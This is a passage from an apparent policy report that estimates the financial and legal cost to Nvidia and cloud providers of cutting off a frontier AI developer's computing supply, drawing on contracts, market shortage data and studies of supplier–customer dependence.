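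Kress described Nvidia's support for the second, unnamed frontier lab as "selective credit enhancement", which means making a borrower look safer to lenders.

### Take-or-pay contracts

Before it listed in 2025, CoreWeave told investors that nearly all its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay even for capacity they don't use. These contracts protect a provider if a customer no longer wants the capacity, but not if the provider refuses to supply it.

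A take-or-pay contract can therefore raise a provider's cost of refusing a developer. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion a year without a long contract, and the provider thinks there is a 60% chance the developer will stay next year. Refusing the developer would lose the provider an expected $6 billion of revenue. If the developer has a firm contract and can afford to honour it, the provider would lose the full $10 billion.

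Nvidia has also signed take-or-pay contracts as the buyer. It promises to rent part of a neocloud's new data centre if nobody else does, and in exchange takes a share of what the neocloud earns above the guaranteed minimum. At the end of July, Nvidia's commitments under these contracts totalled up to $36 billion. The amount falls as other customers use the capacity, and the neocloud can take capacity back from Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more.

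A neocloud might earn $10 billion a year from one data centre, with Nvidia guaranteeing at least $4 billion. If the neocloud evicted every tenant and found no others, Nvidia would pay it $4 billion a year, so its revenue would fall by $6 billion instead of $10 billion. Nvidia would at least get computing power it could use for its own research.

The arrangement may also make neoclouds less dependent on frontier developers. Kress said lenders usually want a single long-term customer to commit to a whole data centre before they finance it. With Nvidia's promise, a neocloud can borrow against a mix of smaller customers. It could then turn away any one of them more easily, but would find it harder to oppose Nvidia.

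Nvidia has also taken on data-centre leases for other companies. The leases are worth about $20 billion, run for roughly fifteen years and should begin in fiscal 2028 or 2029. Nvidia expects to pass them on to third parties. If it refused to supply a developer that was meant to take over a lease, it would have to find another tenant or pay the rent itself.

### Supply commitments and debt

In October 2026, Nvidia had $390 billion in commitments to its own suppliers, most of the $540 billion that Tom's Hardware gives as its total commitments to suppliers and customers. Of the $279 billion it had promised suppliers by July, $267 billion was due by January 2029. The newer contracts may last longer. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress said in November that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

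If OpenAI's systems needed 13% of these supplies, in line with the middle estimate of its share of Nvidia's revenue, about $51 billion of the commitments would be for OpenAI. Nvidia would lose less than this if it refused to supply OpenAI. It can use the memory and factory time to make processors for other customers, and it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at a cost. Its loss would be limited to what it could neither use nor cancel, which depends on demand from other customers.

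Nvidia's debt gives it little reason to fear a refusal. It borrowed $25 billion in June 2026, bringing its total debt to about $33 billion, but its operating income in the July quarter was nearly twice that, and interest was less than half a per cent of that income.

Cloud companies are more exposed to their lenders. Oracle announced in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, in debt and new shares, to build capacity for customers including OpenAI. CoreWeave's borrowing is tied more directly to individual customers. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI, and it generally uses the chips and customer contracts as security. If CoreWeave cut off OpenAI, it would lose the income meant to repay the loan. Its lenders would have a strong interest in that decision and might be able to demand early repayment.

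### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call it circular when a supplier gives a customer money or credit that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 in a developer, which spends it on renting computing power from a cloud provider. The provider uses $7 of it to buy chips that cost Nvidia $2 to make. Nvidia reports $5 of gross profit and owns shares that it bought for $10, but it has paid out $12 in cash and received $7. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has lost $5 overall despite the gross profit it reported.

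In this example, Nvidia's revenue is genuine in the accounting sense, but its value depends on the developer's value. If the developer failed, it would also stop buying chips and might leave Nvidia with rent to pay under a guarantee. These losses would happen at the same time, probably when other AI companies were in trouble too.

Much like the critics, the investor Tunguz (2026) connects Nvidia's growth outside the hyperscalers to longer payment terms and to $581 billion in supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shares. This includes $101 billion of shares in start-ups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips. The total overstates how much Nvidia finances its customers, because $279 billion of it, nearly half, is money Nvidia had promised to its own suppliers.

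Nvidia's cash-flow statement gives a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue it could have funded by buying shares. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the half-year to July 2026, equal to 24% of its revenue for the period. The true proportion must be lower, because some of the money went to companies other than AI developers, and developers spend part of what they raise on salaries, electricity and other companies' chips. The figure excludes guarantees, which may also have made some sales possible.

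In August, Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" but argued that the labs' technology and demand were real, the investments were a small part of Nvidia's expected free cash flow, and "our risk is limited" because the equipment could serve other customers. Outside investors also have to judge many of these projects for themselves. Nvidia has announced partnerships with six large financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from third parties.

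Her point about equipment applies better to the chips than to the rest of Nvidia's exposure. Another tenant, if there is one, could take over the Ohio buildings and relieve Nvidia of some of the rent, but no other customer can restore the value of shares in a failed developer. Nvidia also no longer owns most of the chips it has sold, so cloud companies and their lenders benefit first from moving them to other users.

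Nvidia's answer, that the machines could be redeployed, may be stronger if supply is withheld from a developer than if a bubble bursts. The critics mainly fear a slump in which many AI companies fail at once and nobody wants the spare machines. But a government might ask Nvidia to cut off one developer while demand from the others was still high. Redeployment would then be more plausible, unless the reason for the cut-off also frightened away other customers or led the government to restrict them too.

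The US securities regulator is examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, but this is not yet evidence for either side. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and the specific issues are unknown. The press reports it cites point to a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country, which has no obvious connection with guarantees.

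### Contractual rights to stop supplying

A supplier's legal position depends first on whether its contract allows it to stop supplying the developer. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts with cloud providers, and these are mostly confidential. The standard terms that providers publish for ordinary customers show what rights a provider has before negotiating. The table summarises the terms that three providers had published by 2025.

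| Provider | Main grounds for suspending a customer | Terms on governments and the law |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Security risk, possible legal liability, breach of the agreement, unpaid bills | Amazon may end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities" |
| Google | Breach of the acceptable use policy that the customer does not correct within 24 hours of a request, or a threat to the service or other customers | Google may suspend immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it |
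| Microsoft | Breach of the acceptable use policy, security problems, unpaid bills | Customers may not use the service in ways that a law or government order prohibits |

Amazon's terms are unusually broad because they would let it close an account at a government's request, without waiting for a legal order. Amazon could also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. Google would need to reasonably believe that the law required a suspension. Microsoft could rely on an order addressed only to the developer, since a developer that ignored the order would also be breaking Microsoft's policy.

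Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. A company making a commitment that large has every reason to negotiate away a supplier's right to close its account at a month's notice. Some contracts do allow suppliers an easy exit. From 2027, SpaceXAI can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, without having to prove any wrongdoing by Anthropic.

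Acceptable use policies are a weaker basis for cutting off a dangerous training project. They prohibit things like illegal activity, cyberattacks and promoting violence, and a developer training a model that might later prove dangerous may not have done any of these. The provider would have a better case if the developer's AI agents had already broken into other companies' systems from the provider's machines.

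Nvidia can refuse new orders more easily than a cloud provider can end a long contract. Its small backlog suggests it has few long-term promises to deliver, although it would have to honour or settle orders it had already accepted. It might also have made promises about supply as part of its investments and guarantees.

### Who would owe damages

If a supplier voluntarily stops supplying a developer without a contractual right to do so, it breaks the contract and owes the developer damages. Under US law, these are usually the extra cost of a replacement. If a developer was paying $10 billion a year and had to pay $13 billion a year elsewhere for the remaining two years, the direct damages would be $6 billion. The developer might also claim lost profits, which could be far larger if no replacement was available.

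Contracts often limit such claims. Amazon's standard terms exclude lost profits and cap its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A frontier developer may have negotiated a higher cap, and some courts will not enforce a cap when the breach involved deliberate wrongdoing. The developer could also ask a judge to order the provider to keep the machines running during the case.

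Under the commercial code that governs sales of goods in nearly all US states, a seller is not liable for failing to deliver if it was complying in good faith with a binding government order, even if the order later proves invalid. Courts apply a similar rule to services. Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control stop it from performing. Amazon's standard clause includes "acts or orders of government". A company that chooses to grant a request, rather than obey an order, will find it hard to argue that events were outside its control.

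An informal government request can sometimes excuse a supplier from meeting its contract. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. The government had pressed the manufacturer, mostly informally, to put military orders first. An appeals court held that this could excuse the delays, partly because the government had the statutory power to insist. A cloud provider could make the same argument if the government had the power to order a suspension but chose to ask first. The argument would be much weaker if the request came from a safety institute with no such power.

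If a binding government order stopped a developer from using capacity it had contracted for, each side would normally bear its own losses. The developer would not have to pay for that capacity, and the provider would still have to pay its lenders and landlords. If the developer had provoked the order by breaking the law or the contract, the provider might be able to claim the rest of the promised payments from the developer. The government would not necessarily owe anyone compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable contract when the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output.

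An order alone would not cancel Nvidia's guarantees. OpenAI would still owe SB Energy rent unless the lease excused payment, and Nvidia would have to pay the part it guaranteed if OpenAI defaulted.

For the cloud provider in the earlier hypothetical, protection from damages would reduce the cost of refusing to supply the developer only from $18.8 billion to $17.8 billion. An order that bound every supplier could reduce it further. The developer's shares would fall and its creditors would call in guarantees largely regardless of what one provider did, so those losses would no longer be a reason for that provider to disobey. If the provider excluded them entirely, its cost of refusing would be $12.8 billion, nearly all from lost rent and data centres it still had to pay for.

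## Market evidence: whether other buyers would take the capacity

If Nvidia had cut off one developer in late 2026, it could probably have sold the chips to other customers. It would have struggled to replace several developers at once, and buildings are harder to reuse than chips.

### A market short of chips

In August 2026 Nvidia's customers were planning purchases that would double its revenue in fiscal 2028. Nvidia forecast growth of only about 70%, which Kress called "a supply-constrained outlook" on the August earnings call (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) also treats the figure as a limit on supply rather than a forecast of demand. The forecast still exceeded analysts' revenue expectations by about $100 billion,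 according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

In November 2026, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Kress, its chief financial officer, repeated the forecast on 1 December, after the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in late November. She said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*). The shortage is at least a year old. In Nvidia's results for the October quarter of 2025, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", meaning the processors that cloud companies rent out for AI.

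Nvidia's spending on parts is better evidence of demand than its statements, because any company wants investors to believe that demand is strong. *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that Nvidia accepted a lower margin because of memory prices and more than doubled its commitments to suppliers in the July quarter, mostly to secure memory for the next few years. A company that doubted its orders would be unlikely to do this. Memory makers had sold out well before then. In October 2025, SK Hynix announced that customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output of memory chips.

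Another bottleneck is advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC mounts a processor and its high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon. TSMC more than doubled its advanced packaging capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. Nvidia was still adding packaging suppliers in November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

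### What rental prices imply

Rental prices for Nvidia's processors have risen, even for old models. Kress said in November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at up to twice the original price. She said the rental price of the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, and every cloud that Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia capacity. She attributed this to people using far more tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for, because token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May.

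A cloud provider with an old contract might therefore gain by losing its tenant. Suppose it rents out a processor at $4 an hour, of which $0.50 covers electricity and other running costs, and the market price has since risen by 60% to $6.40. If the processor sits idle for three months and then rents at the market price, the provider earns 26% more after running costs in the first year than it would have from the old tenant, a resale fraction of 1.26. This is before counting damages and the provider's other losses.

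This works for a few thousand processors. A provider that evicted OpenAI would put hundreds of thousands on the market at once, which would lower the price. If the price fell back to $4, the same three-month gap would give a resale fraction of 0.75. Kress's figure of twice the original price is a maximum, and many renewals must have been cheaper.

### How long the queue is

Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much unmet demand could replace a lost customer. Revenue should be about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly twice the $215.9 billion reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). If customers want twice that amount again in fiscal 2028, demand would be $847 billion. A 75% increase in supply would meet $741 billion of it, leaving $106 billion of orders unfilled.

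The AI labs that Nvidia supports financially should account for roughly a quarter of its business that year, or $185 billion. Some of the unfilled orders are presumably theirs. If their share is also a quarter, other customers are waiting for about $79 billion of products. Nvidia could then sell those customers 43% of what it had meant to sell the labs.

If only OpenAI stopped buying, Nvidia could resell almost all of OpenAI's share. The middle estimate of OpenAI's purchases is $92 billion, and by the same reasoning, other buyers are waiting for about $93 billion worth.

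These estimates depend heavily on how closely customers' purchases will match their forecasts. Huang said in August that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher", so doubling may understate demand. But buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, or order the same thing from several sellers. Cisco, which made most of the internet's networking equipment during the dot-com boom, treated such orders as real demand and wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001.

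### Buildings, power and large buyers

A customer waiting for chips may have nowhere to put them. Huang said companies now have to arrange land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was having chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia charges all its customers the same prices and favours those whose sites and financing are ready. If a developer were refused chips, Nvidia would therefore offer them to companies with spare powered space, and there may be few of those.

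The obvious place for another buyer to use the capacity would be the refused developer's own sites, if that buyer could move in. A rival lab could use a large training site with few changes. Ordinary businesses usually want small amounts of computing in several regions, so a landlord might have to divide the site and add equipment. A developer that owned its building could keep other buyers out. Some frontier labs have started to build their own data centres, and Nvidia gave this as one reason for its growth outside the hyperscalers in the October quarter.

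Chips that Broadcom designs for OpenAI are harder still to place, with a resale fraction near zero once TSMC has made them.

The size of the orders also limits who could take them. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, of which $40 billion would go to Nvidia. OpenAI might take 2.3 gigawatts in fiscal 2028, and very few other companies could spend the required $138 billion on their own. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to invest a total of $1.3 trillion in 2027. They could absorb OpenAI's capacity by spending about 11% more, or all the capacity meant for the supported labs by spending 21% more.

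However, the hyperscalers would be spending partly because they expect rent from the same labs. The cloud industry's backlog rose from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to cloud providers equal as much as 39% of that total, though the providers have already earned some of the money. A cloud company that lost a large part of its backlog would be more likely to cut its own chip orders than to take over another buyer's.

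### If demand fell everywhere

Stopping a leading developer could raise or lower demand from the others. If OpenAI had to close a service, many of its users would go to Anthropic, Google or a company running open models, and those companies would need more chips. Open models already give Nvidia some demand that doesn't depend on the frontier labs. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, grew about 35-fold in the year to November.

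Lenders might conclude that a government could stop any developer, and so charge more for loans or refuse to lend. That could quickly reduce the labs' orders. A government worried about one lab's project might also restrict similar projects elsewhere.

The next table extends the estimate of Nvidia's queue to cases where demand from all remaining customers falls by the percentage in the first column.

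| Fall in other customers' demand | Resale fraction if Nvidia refuses OpenAI | Resale fraction if Nvidia refuses all supported labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

An eighth less demand would eliminate the whole queue. That is a small drop for an industry that has doubled its purchases in a year, and it is the best reason to doubt that the current shortage would protect Nvidia.

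The labs also cause much of the shortage. Kress estimated in November that the major frontier labs would provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, or roughly $59 billion if that revenue totals about $393 billion. If these are broadly the same companies as the labs Nvidia expects to support, their purchases will triple to $185 billion, and the labs will account for about 40% of Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028.

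### Where a refused developer could go

A developer that Nvidia refused would have several other sources of chips, and the largest developers already use some of them.

| Alternative | Developers' commitments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million | Google competes with the developers that rent them |
| Amazon's Trainium | Anthropic trains models on it; OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts | The chips run mainly in Amazon's own data centres |
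| AMD's processors | OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts | Developers have less experience with AMD's software |
| OpenAI's own chip | OpenAI and Broadcom plan 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | The design is new and suits a narrower range of work |

Anthropic would find it easiest to manage without Nvidia because it already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI has relied on Nvidia much more, but its plans with AMD and Broadcom total 16 gigawatts, compared with about 12 gigawatts in existing and planned commitments for Nvidia systems. On the August call, an analyst said OpenAI had just presented its own chip, Jalapeño, and claimed it was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models for a single service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work in any cloud. He said he had "100% confidence" that the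 labs would keep buying from Nvidia for a long time.

None of these alternatives could replace Nvidia within a few months. Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom all need high-bandwidth memory and use TSMC for their most advanced chips, so the shortage limits them too. A refusal by Nvidia would therefore hurt a buyer most during a shortage, which is also when refusing would cost Nvidia least. As in the earlier example of two suppliers with full machines, Nvidia would also have less reason to fear losing the sale to a rival.

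Over a longer period, buyers might swap suppliers. Suppose Nvidia sells OpenAI's processors to a cloud company that would otherwise have bought from AMD. AMD then has processors left over, and OpenAI can buy them. OpenAI could also offer more than the market price, as could Anthropic, whose sales had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. Either developer would lose time and money but might end up with nearly as much computing power as before. Nvidia would also have to consider that a developer might never come back once it had rewritten its software for other chips.

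### OpenAI's move beyond Microsoft

OpenAI has already changed its suppliers once, when Microsoft would not build as much capacity as OpenAI wanted. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In June 2024 the two companies announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's data centres, at first as an extension of Microsoft's cloud.

In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any new business first but could take it elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Over the following months OpenAI signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI made its large new commitment to Azure. Amazon announced its first large contract with OpenAI a few days later.

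Other sellers were thus very willing to take business that Microsoft had turned down. CoreWeave's first contract with OpenAI was worth up to $11.9 billion. According to the news site Semafor, Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion more of CoreWeave's capacity, and OpenAI took it instead. CoreWeave easily found another buyer, but that buyer was a frontier developer. If a government had asked suppliers not to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave would have had to find a different one.

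Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects totalling about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe, largely because it had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training. Google took over some of that capacity outside the United States, and Meta took over some within it.

Microsoft only declined to expand, though, and kept OpenAI's existing services running throughout. The move was also slow. Builders started work on OpenAI's main site with Oracle, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first Nvidia machines arrived a year later. A developer suspended overnight by its provider would have to rely for that year on whatever capacity it could rent elsewhere. No one had told Oracle or CoreWeave that OpenAI's work was dangerous, so their eagerness to serve it is good evidence of how rivals respond to a purely commercial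 refusal, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a public warning.

### An estimate for Nvidia

These figures provide most of the inputs to the decision rule for Nvidia. The estimate below treats all the labs that Nvidia expects to support as one customer and assumes that Nvidia refuses to supply it for all of fiscal 2028. A quarter of $741 billion is $185 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, Nvidia would earn about $134 billion of gross profit on it.

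In the scenario in the third column below, Nvidia also loses a fifth of the nearly $50 billion it has invested in frontier labs. In the last column's scenario, it loses the whole investment and has to pay all $13 billion of its guarantees outside Ohio. The table omits the Ohio guarantees because none of the leases there should have begun by then.

| Resale fraction | Gross profit lost ($ billion) | Plus a fifth of the investments | Plus all the investments and $13 billion of guarantees |
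|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 144 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 77 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 23 | 76 |

If Nvidia resold half the business and took a modest loss on the shares, refusing would cost it $77 billion. That is about one quarter's profit, based on the $77.5 billion in operating income it reported for the October quarter.

A resale fraction of 0.9 is too optimistic for a refusal this large if the estimate of Nvidia's queue is right. It fits a refusal of OpenAI alone much better. In that case, Nvidia would give up about $67 billion of gross profit and recover all but $7 billion through resale. If its $30 billion investment also fell by a fifth, Nvidia would lose another $6 billion, for a total loss of $13 billion.

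The next table starts from the $77 billion estimate and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Cost of refusing ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale fraction | 0.9 to 0 | 23 to 144 | 121 |
| Loss on investments | 10% to 100% | 72 to 117 | 45 |
| Labs' share of revenue | 15% to 25% | 50 to 77 | 27 |
| Guarantees called | None to $13 billion | 77 to 90 | 13 |
| Gross margin | 72% to 73% | 77 to 78 | 1 |

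The share of capacity that a supplier could resell matters most by far, and it determines how much the length of the refusal matters. Losing the labs for three years would cost Nvidia $40 billion of gross profit if it could resell 90% of the chips, and $403 billion if it could resell none.

The table leaves out damages and the cost of parts that Nvidia has promised to buy. The parts for the labs' chips would cost about $51 billion. If Nvidia could neither cancel nor reuse them, its loss would rise by about $51 billion with no resale, but by only $5 billion at a resale fraction of 0.9.

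It also leaves out shareholders' reaction, which may bear little relation to lost profit. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 36% in the month to 17 November, a period that included Huang's resignation (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That day, Nvidia reported record revenue and raised its forecast. A chief executive considering refusing the labs could reasonably fear a fall in the share price much larger than anything in the table.

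A later refusal could cost Nvidia much more. Supply may have caught up with demand by the early 2030s, in which case Nvidia would recover a smaller fraction through resale. It would also bear the Ohio guarantees.

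## Statistical studies of suppliers with a few large customers

The estimates of what Nvidia would lose by refusing a developer depend on forecasts and on guesses about resale. In ordinary industries, researchers have measured what happened to thousands of suppliers with a few large customers, including some that lost those customers. These studies can show what losing a customer costs a supplier, but not whether a supplier would refuse a customer when asked, because the suppliers that lost customers lost them to bankruptcy or a binding order and had little choice.

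### Profits

The rule that requires Nvidia to disclose its largest customers also gives researchers data on other American companies. *Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) used these disclosures to score each supplier by squaring each major customer's share of its sales and adding the squares. A supplier whose only major customers account for 30% and 20% of its sales scores 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and a supplier with only one customer scores 1.

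Suppliers with higher customer-concentration scores earned higher returns. They had lower gross margins, as one would expect if large customers bargain hard. But Fox Business' *More Customers Aren't Always Better, Survey Finds* (2012) reports that they also spent less on selling and administration and held less inventory.

However, Patatoukas included only profitable suppliers, so his results would exclude any firm that lost money because of pressure from its largest customer. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2013), in *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, also included suppliers with operating losses, which accounted for about a fifth of their 49,760 yearly observations from 1977 to 2007. Among profitable firms they largely confirmed Patatoukas's result, but in the whole sample suppliers with a more concentrated customer base earned less.

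The difference came mainly from young firms, those public for seven years or less. Return on assets averaged −0.7% for the fifth of young firms with the least concentrated customers and −8.9% for the most concentrated fifth. Selling and administrative costs were 38% of sales in the first group and 69% in the second. Among older firms, concentration had no significant effect on returns once the researchers controlled for size, growth and debt.

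Irvine and colleagues think the reason is that suppliers spend money to serve a particular customer and cannot easily cut those costs if its orders fall. The published version, *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle* (Irvine, Park and Yildizhan, 2016), emphasizes the age of the relationship instead of the age of the firm. It proposes that concentration reduces profits early in a relationship and raises them later.

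This change matters for Oracle, an old company whose very large contract with OpenAI is new. Oracle has little to fear from concentration if the risk depends on the company's age, but it is at the most dangerous stage if the risk depends on the age of the relationship. CoreWeave, which went public only in 2025, looks vulnerable on either measure.

Refusing a large customer would be costly for the supplier at both stages. Early on, the supplier has not yet earned back the money it has spent, and later it would give up a profitable customer. But these findings are mostly correlations, and a struggling young firm may depend on one customer because it has failed to attract others.

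The average supplier in the 2013 study scored 0.10, the same as a firm with a single major customer that buys 32% of its output. Microsoft, which gets 11% of its revenue from OpenAI, would score 0.012 on that customer. Oracle would score 0.22 if OpenAI came to provide 47% of its revenue. The findings would therefore be more relevant to Oracle at that level than they are to Microsoft now.

The type of customer also seems to matter. Cohen and Li (2020), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability*, found that profits rose with dependence on large government customers and fell with dependence on large corporate ones. *Customer concentration types and public debt contracts* reports that concentration generally raises a company's borrowing costs in the bond market, but that companies with the US government as a major customer pay less. This may help explain why the firms in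 Pfeffer and Salancik's studies that sold more to a government were more willing to do what it wanted.

### Lenders and failing customers

Lenders usually see dependence on a few customers as a risk. *Customer concentration and loan contract terms* (Campello and Gao, 2017) found that banks charged higher interest to suppliers that depended more on a few customers, imposed more conditions on them and lent to them for shorter periods. The effects were stronger when the customer was in financial trouble or the supplier had invested heavily in the relationship. Both circumstances would apply to a cloud provider that had borrowed to build data centres for a developer with weak finances.

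*Reputation and loan contract terms* (2016) links long relationships with major customers to cheaper loans with looser conditions, on the theory that a large customer has already checked that the supplier is sound. If so, a provider that cut off such a customer might lose this informal endorsement as well as the revenue.

*Inter-firm linkages and the wealth effects of financial distress along the supply chain* (Hertzel, Li and colleagues, 2008) found that suppliers' share prices fell significantly when a customer was heading for bankruptcy. The study dated each customer's distress by the largest fall in the customer's market value in the year before the bankruptcy filing.

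*Spreading the Misery* (Kolay, Lemmon and Tashjian, 2016) measured how suppliers' shares performed over the five days around the first public news that a customer was in trouble. On average, they did 7.3% worse than expected. The loss was 19% if the customer seemed unlikely to survive as an independent company. Suppliers lost little or nothing if the customer had a sound business but too much debt, and would very probably reorganise.

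This supports the idea that the cost of a suspension depends heavily on whether the customer will come back. But a developer whose supplier ended the relationship has more reason to stay away than a reorganised company does.

Kolay and colleagues also found larger losses among suppliers that relied more on the failing customer, spent more on research or worked in more concentrated industries. In the year after the customer's bankruptcy, suppliers had lower margins and higher selling costs, but these effects seemed temporary. Most suppliers were apparently paying to replace the customer rather than losing profit permanently.

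*The Financial Implications of Supply Chain Changes* estimates that suppliers' loan spreads, the interest they pay above a benchmark rate, rise by roughly 20% after a customer goes bankrupt. For a company with $100 billion of debt and a spread of 2 percentage points, that would add $400 million a year in interest once it had refinanced all its debt. Oracle could probably bear that increase, but it would be in more danger if lenders refused to lend to it at all.

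### When supplies stop

A government considering a cut-off would also want to know how badly it would hurt the developer. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) used major natural disasters in the United States over 30 years to study how disruptions to suppliers affect their customers. A hurricane strikes a supplier for reasons unrelated to its customers, so how the customers fare afterwards is good evidence of how much they needed that supplier.

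Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and their market value by about 1% after a disaster hit one of their suppliers. Each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2025) studied 52 disasters and again found that customers' sales growth fell by about 3 percentage points.

The damage occurred only when the supplier's product was hard to replace, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by the type of good and by the supplier's research spending and patents. Nvidia's processors would surely count as hard to replace by the research and patent measures. Ordinary cloud capacity might not, except during a shortage.

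The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, even if the disaster had not hit them directly. If Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, the companies that provide the developer's buildings and electricity could lose business and would have reason to lobby against the refusal. A rival chipmaker or cloud provider could gain, since its product would replace Nvidia's.

Companies in larger groups seem better able to cope with disruptions at their suppliers. Alviarez, Fujiy and colleagues (2026) found that disasters at foreign suppliers reduced American importers' total purchases by up to 25 percentage points, and that importers outside multinational groups cut back about twice as much as those inside them. A stand-alone AI developer might likewise suffer more than one that, like Google DeepMind, has a large parent company.

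None of these three studies measures how much a supplier loses when it chooses to stop deliveries. The suppliers hit by disasters wanted to resume deliveries as soon as they could, so a deliberate cut-off could last much longer than those disruptions.

### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

Export controls are the closest case to a supplier having to drop a healthy customer. The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies, and American firms need a licence to sell controlled products to those on the stricter lists. The department usually refuses. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches the dates on which the department added Chinese companies to the lists with a database of suppliers and customers.

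The share-price study covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 American suppliers. To study sales and profits, the researchers compared 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a customer's listing to three years after. They used confidential bank data to study the loans of 71 affected suppliers.

| Outcome | Estimated change for affected suppliers |
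|---|---|
| Market value, within 20 trading days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit, relative to assets | −25% |
| Cash flow, relative to assets | −20% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Investment | No significant change |
| Number of customers | −13% |
| Term loans that banks had committed | −47% |

(The last two percentages are conversions of the paper's regression coefficients.)

The average supplier lost $857 million of market value, which comes to about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers. The paper's total counts each supplier once, even if several of its customers were listed at different times. Results varied widely, and in a quarter of the events the supplier's shares did at least 2.4% better than expected.

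The fall in market value is small compared with the fall in profit. If investors had expected a supplier to lose a quarter of its operating profit permanently, its shares should have fallen by far more than 2.5%. Investors may have thought the loss would be temporary, already priced in some of it, or failed to foresee how much other Chinese business the supplier would lose. A chief executive who judged the cost of refusing a customer by the first month's share price could therefore badly underestimate it.

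The estimates from company accounts are less precise than they appear in the table. The fall in revenue could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the evidence for a fall in operating profit is weaker still. Crosignani and colleagues also left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This may bias the results towards suppliers that suffered more, although the researchers report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

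### Whether they found new customers

In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers did not significantly increase their number of customers in the United States, and they did not shift towards customers in Europe or in allied Asian countries such as Japan and South Korea. American customers made up a larger share of the total only because the suppliers had lost their Chinese customers.

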